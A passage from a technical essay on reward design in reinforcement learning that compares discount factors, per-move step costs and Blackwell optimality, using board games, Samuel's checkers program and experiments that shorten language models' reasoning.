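The common setting of γ = 0.99 lies between these two figures. If a loss scores −1, the 100-move policy is worth 0.366 and the 10-move policy 0.181, so the learner chooses the sure win. If a loss scores 0, the 10-move policy is worth 0.543, and the learner chooses that policy instead. A programmer who switches from the first scale to the second, perhaps because the network's output has to lie between 0 and 1, can make the player lose 40% of its games without changing γ.

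Adding 1 to both rewards and then halving them converts the first scale to the second. Halving doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it halves every policy's value. Without a discount, adding 1 doesn't change the ranking either, because every game ends once and every policy's value rises by exactly 1.

With a discount, the extra 1 arrives at the end of the game and is worth γ^T, where T is the game's length. It has become a prize for finishing, worth 0.904 after 10 moves and 0.366 after 100 when γ = 0.99. Its effect on the player is the same as that of a step cost, as a little algebra shows:

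γ^T = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)).

The right-hand side is a constant minus a penalty of 1 − γ for each move, discounted as usual. Raising both rewards by 1 at γ = 0.99 is therefore equivalent to keeping them at +1 and −1 and adding a penalty of 0.01 per move.

Shifting the rewards down has the opposite effect. If a win earns a reward of 0 and a loss −1, a win is worth 0 whenever it comes, so the discount no longer encourages quick wins and only encourages later losses. The 100-move policy is then worth 0 and the 10-move policy −0.4 × γ^10, so the sure win is better at every discount factor.

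A similar problem arises in reward shaping, which adds rewards during play to speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that one common method leaves an extra term at the end of each game, and that this term can change the best policy. The term is a score for the final position multiplied by γ^n, where n is the number of steps played. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for avoiding this, which is that the extra term must not depend on the player's actions. A constant added to every final reward fails this condition, even though it is the same for a win and a loss, because it is multiplied by γ^T and the player's actions affect the game's length, T.

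### The step cost that maximises wins per move

So far the choice of c has depended on the designer's taste, but c has a correct value if the designer wants as many wins as possible in a long session.

Over many games, a policy's wins divided by its moves approach p/d, its winning chance divided by its average game length. Let ω be the highest value of p/d that any policy achieves, and set the step cost to 2ω. The starting value of a policy is then

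2p − 1 − 2ωd = 2(p − ωd) − 1.

By the definition of ω, p is never greater than ωd, so no policy has a value above −1. A policy reaches −1 only if p = ωd, so the best policies under this step cost are exactly the ones that win most often per move.

The argument also works in reverse. If the best policy at step cost c has a starting value of −1, then 2p − cd is 0 for that policy and at most 0 for any other, so c/2 is the highest achievable number of wins per move. A designer who finds a starting value of −1 therefore knows that c is right, even without knowing ω beforehand.

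In the dollar game, the 100-move policy gets 0.01 wins per move and the 10-move policy gets 0.06, so the correct step cost is 0.12. The starting value is then 1 − 12 = −11 for the 100-move policy and 0.2 − 1.2 = −1 for the 10-move policy.

At the correct step penalty, starting a game is worth −1, the same as losing before making a move. This is because the penalty for each move equals what that move could have earned in another game.

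Uribe Muriel and colleagues prove a version for money instead of wins. If the step cost equals the highest average payout per move, here $0.02, the best policy is the one that achieves that average, and its starting value is 0. The 10-move policy gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and the 100-move policy gets 1 − 2 = −1. They present this as a case of Charnes and Cooper's 1962 result on maximising a ratio of two quantities. The proof assumes that every policy's games eventually end and that the opponent does not adapt.

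Payout per move and wins per move can favour different policies, because only payout per move counts losses against the player. For example, a policy that plays 5-move games, winning half and losing half, gets 0.1 wins per move, more than the 10-move policy's 0.06, but its payout per move is zero. A designer who cares about losses should use payout per move. Wins per move treats a draw the same as a loss, and its proof requires a reward of −1 for both. The proof for payout per move works with any reward for a draw.

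Decision Snakes and Ladders, a version of the dice game in which the player has choices to make, gives a less extreme example. The policy with the best chance of winning wins 97.2% of its games but takes 84.6 steps on average. If it loses all its other games, its payout is about 0.011 per step. A policy that took half as many steps would have a higher payout per step if it won more than 73.6% of its games, and more wins per step if it won more than 48.6%.

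A step cost suits a designer who wants the most wins in a long session, because the average penalty depends only on the average length of games, which also determines how many games fit into the session. If some moves take longer than others, the designer can base the cost of each move on the seconds it takes, since the proof by Uribe Muriel and colleagues allows each action to have its own cost.

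### Finding the right cost

The designer doesn't know the best payout per move in advance, but the starting value shows which way to adjust c. If the best policy at a given c has a positive starting value, its payout per move is higher than c, so c is too low. If the value is negative, every policy's payout per move is below c, so c is too high. The same test works for wins per move, except that the starting value is compared with −1 instead of 0.

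This gives a simple search:

1. Begin with a range that must contain the answer. With payments of +1 and −1 and games of at least one move, the best payout per move cannot exceed 1. If some policy wins more than it loses, it is also above 0.
2. Set c to the middle of the range and train a player with no discount.
3. Look at the value of the starting position. If it is positive, keep the upper half of the range, and if it is negative, keep the lower half.
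4. Repeat until the value is 0 or the range is narrow enough.

Each round halves the range, so narrowing a range of width D to a precision of ε takes about log₂(D/ε) rounds. Starting from a width of 1, ten rounds locate the step cost to within 0.001.

*Optimal Nudging* speeds this up by using the size of the starting value as well as its sign. In one example, the answer lies between 0 and D, the designer tries D/4, and the starting value is D/3. These figures narrow the range to 5D/24, about a fifth of its width. In five million artificial cases, one round cut the range to less than 20% of its width on average.

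The search can often stop early, once the same policy is best at two successive costs and its starting value is positive at one and negative at the other. Each policy's value is linear in c, so a policy that is best at both costs is also best at every cost in between. At one of those costs its value is 0, so it has the best payout per move. In the dollar game, the 10-move policy is best at c = 0.01, with a value of 0.1, and at c = 0.03, with a value of −0.1, so the search can stop there.

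A designer who measures the trained player's results can use an even simpler rule and set the next penalty per move, c, to that player's payout per move. The old policy then has a value of exactly 0, so any policy with a positive value must earn more per move. Starting from c = 0, the first round finds the 100-move policy, which earns 0.01 per move. At c = 0.01, training finds the 10-move policy, which earns 0.02 per move. At c = 0.02, no policy has a positive value, so the search ends.

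Uribe Muriel and colleagues tested their method on small problems. In one, a program decides which customers in a queue to admit to ten servers, and customers pay 8, 4, 2 or 1. The estimate of the best average payment was nearly right after about four rounds, and starting with a range ten times too wide added about three more. In another, a player on a 10 × 10 grid follows a moving target while trying to move as little as possible. The method found the best policy in all ten runs. R-learning, an older method that updates its estimate of the average reward as it learns, ended with at least one wrong action in about half its runs.

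These problems are all far smaller than chess, where training never finds the best policy exactly. A negative starting value in chess is therefore less reliable than a positive one. A positive value, measured over enough games, proves that some policy earns more than c per move, because the trained player is such a policy. A negative value may mean that c is too high, or only that the player needs more training. If the designer lowers c when the player only needed more training, the search discards the half of the range that contains the answer.

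Several full training runs would also take a lot of computation for a program like AlphaZero. Uribe Muriel and colleagues suggest starting each round from the player trained in the last one. That should help when two costs are close and the best policies are similar, but they don't work out the theory.

### Why tuning the discount can miss the best policy

Trying a few discount factors and keeping the player with the most wins per hour is more convenient, but it is not guaranteed to find the best trade-off. Uribe, Lozano and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Discount and speed/execution tradeoffs in Markov Decision Process games* for games that pay +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, where the aim is to win as often as possible in a given time.

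The 5-move policy that wins half its games, for example, has an average result of 0, so its discounted value is 0 whatever the discount factor. The 10-move policy always has a positive value and so ranks higher, although the 5-move policy gets more wins per move. Scoring losses as 0 instead of −1 would fix this case, since the 5-move policy would then have a value of 0.5 × γ^5, the highest of the three when γ is below about 0.964.

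Uncertain game lengths cause a problem that no choice of payments for a loss reliably removes. Compare these three policies:

| Policy | Games won | Length of a game | Payout per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100% | 100 moves | 0.0100 |
| Steady | 80% | 40 moves | 0.0150 |
| Uneven | 80% | 5 or 80 moves, equally likely whether it wins or loses | 0.0141 |

The steady policy has the highest reward per move and the most wins per move. But the slow policy has a higher discounted value than the steady one when γ is above about 0.9915, and the uneven policy does when γ is below about 0.9964. These ranges overlap, so no discount factor makes the steady policy best. If a loss earns a reward of 0, the slow policy has a higher value than the steady one when γ is above about 0.9963, and the ranges still overlap slightly.

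Discounting favours varied game lengths, which helps the uneven policy. Its 5-move games lose almost nothing to the discount, and this more than makes up for its 80-move games unless γ is very close to 1. When γ is that close to 1, the discount is so weak that the slow policy's extra wins outweigh its extra moves. With a step cost of 0.015, the slow, steady and uneven policies have values of −0.5, 0 and −0.0375, so the steady policy is best.

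If each policy's games all had the same length, with lengths differing only between policies, some discount factor γ would always make the policy with the best payout per move optimal. Call that payout ρ and the length of that policy's games D. A policy whose games last d moves has an average result of at most ρd, so its discounted value is at most ρ × d × γ^d. With γ = e^(−1/D), this bound is largest when d = D, and the best policy reaches it. For games of 40 moves, γ would be about 0.975. Real games vary in length, and even if they didn't, the designer would need to know D beforehand.

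### Letting the discount run on into the next game

A discount has a different effect if the learner plays one game after another and its return adds up the discounted results of all of them. A long game then also delays every later win. In the example above, this makes the steady policy best for any γ above about 0.9964, whereas it was never best with separate games.

Whether the program resets the return after each game also determines which way to adjust γ. If it does, moving γ towards 1 makes the learner give less weight to speed, and it ends up maximising its result in a single game. If it doesn't, the games form one long sequence, and moving γ towards 1 makes the learner maximise its reward per move. Two designers could therefore use the same γ and the same rewards and get opposite results.

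The discount factor still has to be high enough for the learner to choose larger rewards that come later. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a choice between a printer loop, which yields an average reward of 1 per step, and a mail loop, which yields 2. If γ is too low, the learner chooses the printer loop, because the mail loop's rewards come later. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes the same point with a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 after five steps. The review *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces the use of a high discount factor as a substitute for maximising the average to work by David Blackwell in 1962, but warns that the approximation has pitfalls.

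A high γ makes learning harder because it makes all the values large and similar. Every position's value includes a common part, equal to the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. In one case from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, the average reward is 7, so the common part is 700 at γ = 0.99. For the steady policy, with a payout of 0.015 per move, the common part is 15 at γ = 0.999, while winning the current game instead of losing it changes the total by at most 2. The network has to learn these small differences on top of a much larger number. Subtracting the best payout per move as a step cost removes the common part, which is why the starting value at the correct cost is 0.

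## Keeping speed a tie-break: how small the reward must be

Many designers want the learner to prefer the quicker of two policies only when both are equally likely to win. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) formalised this aim in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. Among the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, the best is the one with the lowest average cost, counting only successful attempts.

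Keeping speed a strict tie-break means accepting any delay that raises the chance of winning, however small the gain. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to this with the example of a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Walking 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge makes the crossing certain. Swimming gets safer the further upstream the person starts, so at some point the risk becomes tiny, but the strict rule still requires walking all the way to the bridge. A designer who would swim should choose an exchange rate between speed and the chance of winning instead.

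### A safe limit for games without chance

Suppose a game has no dice or hidden information and lasts at most N plies, and that both players play perfectly. Each move then has a certain outcome, so the learner compares, for example, a win in 30 plies with a draw in 12. A step penalty keeps speed a tie-break if every win still scores above every draw and every draw above every loss.

With a step cost of c, the slowest possible win returns 1 − cN. Every draw returns less than 0, so every win beats every draw if 1 − cN is positive, which means c < 1/N. The same limit ensures that every draw beats every loss, because the slowest draw returns −cN, which is then above −1, and every loss returns less than −1.

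Perfect play then leads to the same results as it would without the time penalty. We can show this by working backwards from the end of the game. A player who can win on the last ply does so, and otherwise takes a draw if there is one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier ply. The penalty therefore affects only the choice between moves that lead to the same result.

Connect Four has 42 cells, so N is 42 and the limit is 1/42, or about 0.0238. With perfect play, the first player wins on ply 41 by starting in the middle column, draws by starting next to it, and loses on ply 40 by starting in an edge column. At c = 0.02, these openings return 0.18, −0.84 and −1.80, so they stay in the right order even though the win has lost most of its value.

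At c = 0.05, a draw returns −2.1, while losing on ply 8 returns −1.4. A first player heading for a draw would do better to let the opponent win immediately. The order holds a little beyond 1/42, up to c = 1/35, because the quickest loss takes seven plies. The 1/N limit is simpler to apply because the designer needs to know only the maximum length of the game.

A discount or a quick-win bonus needs no such limit, because both preserve the ranking of results however long the game lasts. Freire and Delgado prove a more general version of the limit. In any problem, every success ranks above every failure if the reward for reaching the goal is larger than the greatest difference that speed can make.

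### Why the limit fails when results are uncertain

A reward that ranks the results correctly can still lead a player to accept a lower chance of winning. Suppose a Connect Four player faces an opponent who makes mistakes, and c is 0.02, which is below 1/42. The player can follow a plan that is certain to win on ply 41, or set a trap that the opponent misses 70% of the time. If the trap works, the player wins on ply 9. If it fails, the player loses on ply 10.

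The certain win returns 0.18. The trap returns 0.82 when it works and −1.20 when it fails, which averages 0.7 × 0.82 − 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.214. The learner therefore sets the trap and lowers its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, even though every win earns more reward than any draw or loss.

Freire and Delgado show that if the reward for success only equals the greatest difference that speed can make, a policy that always succeeds can rank below one that succeeds little more than half the time.

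To prevent this, c must be small compared with g, the gap in average result between the best policies and the next best. Average game lengths differ by less than N, so if c is below g/N, shorter games can never make up for the gap. Without chance and with perfect play, results differ by at least 1, so g is at least 1 and the limit is again 1/N.

Dice can make g very small. If a game's result depends on ten rolls of one die, winning chances are multiples of 1/6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million, and two policies could differ by just that much. In a game of up to 100 plies without draws, c might then have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

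A fallible opponent causes the same difficulty even in a game without dice, because its chance of missing a threat can be any probability. For a given game and opponent, some step cost is small enough, but no single value works for all of them. Freire and Delgado prove this both for a fixed failure penalty combined with a cost per step and for a fixed discount factor, by showing that in each case there is some problem in which the less successful policy scores better.

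Even in a game without chance, a learner that relies on estimated values faces uncertainty. Suppose a network estimates that one move leads to an average result of 0.99 in 20 more plies, and another to 0.95 in 16. After subtracting a step cost of 0.02 per ply, the moves are worth 0.59 and 0.63, so the learner chooses the quicker one. If that move actually lets the opponent force a draw, the learner has given up a win. The reward correctly ranks the win above the draw, but the learner chose between the moves using estimated values.

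A designer can accept a weaker guarantee by deciding how small a drop in the chance of winning can be ignored. In Connect Four, a penalty of 2 × 0.001/42, or about 0.00005, per ply never makes it worthwhile to turn more than one win in a thousand into a loss, because even saving all 42 plies would gain only 0.002. Freire and Delgado give a similar calculation for policies that succeed 90% and 89% of the time. The 90% policy is sure to rank higher if the reward for success is more than 89 times the greatest difference that speed can make.

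A step cost this small is hard to learn from. Saving ten plies would be worth 0.0005, which could easily be smaller than the errors in a neural network's estimates. The learner might keep wasting moves as if the reward were unchanged.

### Blackwell optimality

A designer who uses a discount has to decide how close the discount factor γ should be to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists in any problem with finitely many positions and moves. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof, which is short for a board game against a fixed opponent.

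A policy that wins 30% of its games in 20 plies and loses 10% in 34 has an average return of 0.3γ²⁰ − 0.1γ³⁴. In a game of at most N plies, every policy's average return is a polynomial in γ of degree at most N. Two different polynomials of this kind are equal for at most N values of γ, so any two policies change places at most N times as γ rises. Only finitely many policies make no random choices, and random ones cannot do better than the best of these. So above some value of γ less than 1, no two of these policies change places, and whichever is best stays best all the way to 1.

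Grand-Clément and Petrik call the value of γ above which only Blackwell-optimal policies are best the Blackwell discount factor. Testing a few values of γ is not enough to find it, because a policy that is best at all of them may not be best at another. In one of their examples, the learner can take a reward of 1 now, or receive 6 after one step and lose 8 after two. Taking the 1 is best when γ is below 0.25, the alternative is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and taking the 1 is best again above 0.5. They show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ increases.

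### Why winning comes first and length second

Blackwell optimality gives the tie-break the designer wants when a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The average return is then the average of γ^T over wins, with other games counting as 0. When γ is close to 1, γ^T is close to 1 − (1 − γ)T, so the average return is approximately

p − (1 − γ)E[T; win].

Here p is the chance of winning, and E[T; win] is the average length of won games multiplied by p. The error is at most N²(1 − γ)²/2. For example, a certain win in 40 plies is worth 0.9608 at γ = 0.999, and the approximation gives 0.96.

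As γ approaches 1, the part that depends on length shrinks towards zero, while any difference in p stays the same. A policy with a better chance of winning therefore ranks higher once γ is close enough to 1, however slow it is. If two policies have the same p, the one with quicker wins ranks higher.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the size of the gap in p. To protect a gap of g in a game of at most N plies, it is enough for γ^N to exceed 1 − g, which holds roughly when 1 − γ is below g/N. Protecting a gap of one percentage point in a 200-ply game requires γ above about 0.99995, so the common value of 0.99 is far too low.

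If a loss scores −1, the average result comes first, and the tie-break then depends on lost games too. With l as the chance of losing, the average return is approximately

p − l − (1 − γ)(E[T; win] − E[T; loss]).

Among policies with the same average result, discounting makes the learner favour quick wins and slow losses. Suppose two policies both win 60% of their games and lose the rest. The first finishes every game in 40 plies, while the second takes 50 plies to win and 80 to lose. At γ = 0.999, their expected returns are about 0.192 and 0.201, so the learner chooses the second, even though its games are longer. With a small step cost instead of discounting, it would choose the first.

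### How close to 1 the discount may have to be

The Blackwell discount factor depends on the whole game, and the designer usually doesn't know its value. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general guarantee from the number of positions, the rewards and the probabilities, but it is extremely conservative. For a problem with ten positions, rewards of 1 and −1 and fair coin tosses, their formula requires γ to be within about 10⁻²⁷⁴ of 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round such a γ to 1, removing the discount.

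Most problems probably don't need anything so extreme, but some do need a γ very close to 1. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier guarantees for two-player games with chance and no hidden information, and also gives hard cases. In a ten-position version of one of these, a player can do nothing or accept a reward of −3 to start a run of coin tosses. Nine heads in a row lead to a reward of 1 per step for ever, and a tail sends the player back to the start.

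Paying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.99935. If the player needs 30 heads instead of nine, γ has to be within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Each extra head required roughly halves the permitted distance from 1, so a problem with only a few dozen positions can require a γ impractically close to 1. A board game has a single final result instead of the perpetual income in this example, but too low a γ can still favour a policy that wins much less often if the better policy takes long enough to win.

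### Tokens in place of moves

The most direct experimental test of this theory comes from language models. Many write out their reasoning before answering, and longer reasoning takes more time and computation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a move. The model has no opponent. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model gains nothing by delaying a failure.

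The main theorem applies to responses of limited length. Every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the chance of answering correctly and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest correct responses on average. This also holds when only some policies are available, as with a neural network that cannot represent every policy. If the number of available policies is finite, some discount factor below 1 is high enough to guarantee this outcome.

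A small example shows why the discount factor matters. Two policies always succeed, in either three or four steps, but one takes the four-step route more often. A third policy finishes in two steps and succeeds with probability p. Any discount ranks the quicker of the two reliable policies above the slower one. If that policy takes four steps with probability q, it beats the two-step gamble when

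(1 − q)γ + qγ² > p.

The threshold always lies between p and 1. With q = 0.5, it is about 0.932 if the gamble succeeds 90% of the time and 0.993 if it succeeds 99% of the time. The more often the gamble succeeds, the closer γ must be to 1 to rule it out.

In the experiments, the researchers multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out the formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers. The researchers also limited how far each update could move the model, because a model that changed too quickly could learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

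They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with and without the discount. The table gives the percentage of problems each model answered correctly at the first attempt and its average response length in tokens. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and the other tests are harder.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discount | Length without and with discount |
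|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1, 91.1 | 218, 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8, 64.6 | 491, 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9, 81.1 | 125, 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5, 24.8 | 328, 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0, 61.0 | 1,134, 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0, 19.3 | 1,264, 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5, 29.9 | 554, 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9, 35.7 | 1,060, 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0, 59.5 | 737, 582 |
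| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0, 10.7 | 891, 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2, 27.4 | 522, 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1, 34.8 | 798, 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that these models were writing many unnecessary tokens, and that a discount can remove them with little loss of accuracy.

It is weaker evidence for the theorem, mainly because the researchers required stable training accuracy when they chose γ. They tried several values, kept those at which accuracy on the training problems was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The test results show that such a value existed and that accuracy mostly carried over to new problems, but nobody knows whether the chosen values were above the Blackwell discount factor.

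The theorem also describes the best available policies, which training may not find. The large gains on AMC 2023 suggest that training without a discount didn't find the most accurate policy, because no discount could have improved on that policy's accuracy except by luck on a particular set of problems. Shorter reasoning may have helped the models learn, or the gains may partly be noise. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, Phi-4's improvement amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers.

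The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, with a range of discounts. Stronger discounts made its responses shorter and eventually less accurate, as the theory predicts. This is weak support for the theory, because almost any theory would predict that rewarding brevity strongly enough leads to mistakes.

Several other methods that shorten reasoning by rewarding or penalising length lose too much accuracy for the tokens they save, according to *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026). The paper cites a report by the Kimi Team, which found that models trained with a token limit failed to reason for longer on hard problems. To address this, the team switched the length penalty on and off during training. *Double-Rollout* instead suggests that accuracy falls because the reliability of the reward varies with the length of the response.

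Applying the same discount to easy and hard problems could also cause trouble. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time with 200 reasoning tokens and 80% of the time with 100. It solves a hard problem 30% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 10% of the time with 200. At γ = 0.9995, the longer attempt has the higher expected reward on the easy problem, 0.81 against 0.76. On the hard problem, the longer attempt's expected reward is only 0.04, against 0.09 for the short one, so the model does better by guessing. A discount used for a whole set of problems therefore has to be weak enough for the problem that needs the highest γ. If most of the problems are easy, average accuracy may not reveal that the discount is too strong.

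## Two players: what the opponent does when time counts

The language models in those experiments had no opponent. In a board game the other player also has a reward, and how the designer rewards time determines whether that player tries to shorten the game or prolong it, which matters most in self-play.

### Samuel's checkers program

Wasted moves are among the oldest problems in machine learning. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 that improved by playing. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards to give the current position a "backed-up" score. This procedure, known as minimax, assumes that the program will always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

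In the simplest kind of learning Samuel tried, the program saved each position from its games with its backed-up score. When a later search reached a saved position, the program used the saved score. A three-ply search that ended at a position with a saved three-ply score therefore covered six plies, and the program could save that result too.

Looking further ahead did not help Samuel's checkers program finish a won game. He gives the example of two kings against one, which the stronger side wins from almost any position. After enough games, the program would have saved nearly all these positions with winning scores. Every move would then lead to a winning score, although perhaps only one would bring the win closer. The Hex player had the same problem sixty years later, when all its moves scored above 0.99.

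Samuel's solution was to shrink each score slightly towards zero every time the search backed it up by one ply. A near win then scores higher than a distant one, and a distant loss scores higher than a near one. If two positions differ only in how far away the win or loss is, the program picks "a low-ply alternative if winning and a high-ply alternative if losing".

Samuel reported that several early attempts at learning failed because they did not properly account for this sense of direction, which he thought was very important even for a program that did not learn. He gave no figures for those failures, so his report shows that the problem was real but not how much the shrinking helped.

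### Discounting the result for both players

The modern equivalent is to discount a result of +1 or −1, which also makes the winner hurry and the loser stall. If White wins after T plies, White's return is γ^T and Black's is −γ^T, so the game stays zero-sum.

In a game without chance, a search can find the value of a position from the positions one move later:

value for the player to move = the largest of −γ × (value for the opponent after the move).

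The minus sign reflects that the opponent's gain is the player's loss, and γ accounts for the ply just played. Working back from the end of the game gives a value of γ^d to a position that the player to move can win in d plies, −γ^d to one that it must lose in d plies, and 0 to a draw. The best move is therefore the quickest win, or a draw if no win is available, or the slowest loss if neither is. Perfect players choose by the distance to the end of the game, which some chess endgame tables also record.

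Perfect players make the same choices at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 0.999, because a nearer win is worth more at any γ between 0 and 1. In Connect Four, the first player can win on ply 41 by starting in the middle. At γ = 0.99, that opening is worth 0.662 to the first player and −0.662 to the second, who holds out until ply 41 because any earlier loss would be worse.

A discount shared by both players gives every position a single value, even when the rules allow payments during play. That value is the most one player can guarantee and the least the other can hold it to. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives this as a well-known result for games without chance. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a single value also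 exists when the shared discount factor depends on the position.

A designer could therefore discount only chess positions with few pieces left and still have a well-defined game, but this might not have the intended effect. With a factor of 0.99 in the endgame and no discount before it, an endgame that takes 40 plies to win is worth 0.669 when it begins. Waiting in the middlegame would not reduce that value, so the winning side would have no reason to hurry towards the endgame.

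### Why distant wins and losses look like draws

The size of γ does matter when the players have to weigh probabilities. At γ = 0.99, a certain win in 200 plies is worth 0.134. A gamble that ends the game in 20 plies, with a 59% chance of winning and a 41% chance of losing, is worth (0.59 − 0.41) × 0.99^20 = 0.147, so the learner should take the gamble.

The opponent has the opposite preference, which is just as strange. A certain loss in 200 plies is worth −0.134 to it and the gamble is worth −0.147, so if it could choose, it would take the slow loss over a 41% chance of winning.

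The table shows how the value of a certain result fades at γ = 0.99.

| Plies to the end | Certain win | Certain loss | Gain from winning two plies sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.818 | −0.818 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.366 | −0.366 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.134 | −0.134 | 0.003 |
| 400 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.0004 |

The values of distant wins and losses both approach 0, the value of a draw. If a network's estimates are typically off by 0.05, it can't reliably distinguish a draw from a win 300 plies away. The last column shows that a player far from winning also gains very little by making progress, so the discount rewards progress least when the game is likely to be longest.

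Because distant losses are penalised so little, a player may also take very large risks to avoid a draw. Suppose it can take a certain draw or play a line that wins in 20 plies 20% of the time and loses in 200 plies otherwise. The line is worth 0.2 × 0.818 − 0.8 × 0.134 = 0.056, more than the draw's 0, so the player should accept an 80% chance of losing.

Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, a chess-learning program from the 1990s that used a discount of almost exactly this strength. It scored results as +1, 0 or −1 and trained its estimate for each position towards 0.98 times its estimate two plies later, a factor of about 0.99 per ply.

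Thrun found that learning "failed completely" without a discount, but his explanation differs from Samuel's. NeuroChess learned from its own estimates, and random errors in them could seriously disrupt learning, so the discount was mainly an aid to learning. NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, a conventional program, when both used the same search. The discount gave it a reason to finish won games, but it often failed to win short endgames even with extra material, which Thrun attributed to its short planning horizon.

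### Charging both players for each move

With a step cost of c, a game that White wins after T plies returns 1 − cT to White and −1 − cT to Black. These add up to −2cT, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The players still have opposing interests in who wins, but for a given result, both score higher if the game is shorter.

A penalty on each move is harmless if the opponent is a program that doesn't learn, because its moves don't depend on the reward. In self-play, both sides learn to save moves, so a losing player gives up quickly and the winning side gets little practice against stubborn defence.

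Two evenly matched players may stop competing. In chess, each side can move a knight out and back twice. After these eight plies, the starting position has occurred three times, which allows a draw. With a penalty of c = 0.005 per ply, each player loses 0.04. In an even game of 100 plies, each player loses 0.5 to the penalty and the average result is 0, so both do better with the quick draw. A player gains by playing the longer game only if it expects an average result above 0.46, which means winning more than 73% of the time if no games are drawn. With a smaller penalty, a player needs less of an advantage to gain by playing on, but two equal players still do better with the quick draw.

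The step penalty also invalidates a shortcut in the search. In a zero-sum game, a program needs only one number for each position, and AlphaZero-style searches reverse that number's sign at every ply.

Suppose White can choose between a move that wins after 10 more plies and one that wins after 40. With c = 0.005, White's returns from there are 0.95 and 0.80, and Black's are −1.05 and −1.20. If the network has learned Black's returns correctly and the search reverses their signs to value White's moves, Black's penalty for a long game is counted as a reward for White. The moves then appear to be worth 1.05 and 1.20, so White picks the slower win.

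Subtracting c at every ply inside the search doesn't solve this. Each c changes sign at every ply as the search carries it back, so the terms alternate (−c + c − c …) and cancel in pairs. A win in 11 plies and a win in 41 both score 1 − c, so the faster win earns no extra reward.

A correct search has to keep a separate value for each player. The network can, for example, predict the remaining length L and the result r from White's point of view. White then chooses moves to maximise r − cL, and Black to maximise −r − cL. This corrects the search's arithmetic, but both players still benefit from shorter games, so they may settle for the quick draw.

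### Making the loser pay the winner

A simpler repair is to give the loser the negative of the winner's reward. If the game ends after T plies, the winner receives 1 − cT and the loser receives −(1 − cT). The winner has the same reason to hurry as under a step penalty, but the loser now gains from each extra ply because it makes the loss smaller. A draw is worth 0 however long it takes. Because the two returns always sum to zero, the search can again reverse the sign of the value at each ply.

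The table compares this with the other rewards for games of 20 and 60 plies, using c = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and a quick-win bonus that starts at 0.5 and reaches zero at ply 100.

| Reward | Winner after 20 or 60 | Loser after 20 or 60 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost for both | 0.90 or 0.70 | −1.10 or −1.30 | −0.20 or −0.60 |
| Loser pays 1 − cT | 0.90 or 0.70 | −0.90 or −0.70 | 0 or 0 |
| Discount | 0.818 or 0.547 | −0.818 or −0.547 | 0 or 0 |
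| Bonus for the winner only | 1.40 or 1.20 | −1 or −1 | 0.40 or 0.20 |
| Bonus paid by the loser | 1.40 or 1.20 | −1.40 or −1.20 | 0 or 0 |

The reward can only be given at the end of the game, because the winner and loser aren't known before then. The winner's reward must also stay positive, which again means keeping c below 1/N in a game of at most N plies. Setting c to exactly 1/N gives the scale that Schmidt and colleagues used in the opposition game. Here too, the network needs the move count.

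A quick-win bonus for the winner alone isn't zero-sum either. Suppose two equal players can either draw or take a gamble that gives each a 50% chance of winning at ply 20. The winner gets 1.40 and the loser gets −1, so each player expects (1.40 − 1)/2 = 0.20 from the gamble and 0 from the draw, and both prefer the gamble. If the bonus is also subtracted from the loser's reward, the gamble is worth 0 to both, and a player prefers gambling to a draw only if its chance of winning is above 50%.

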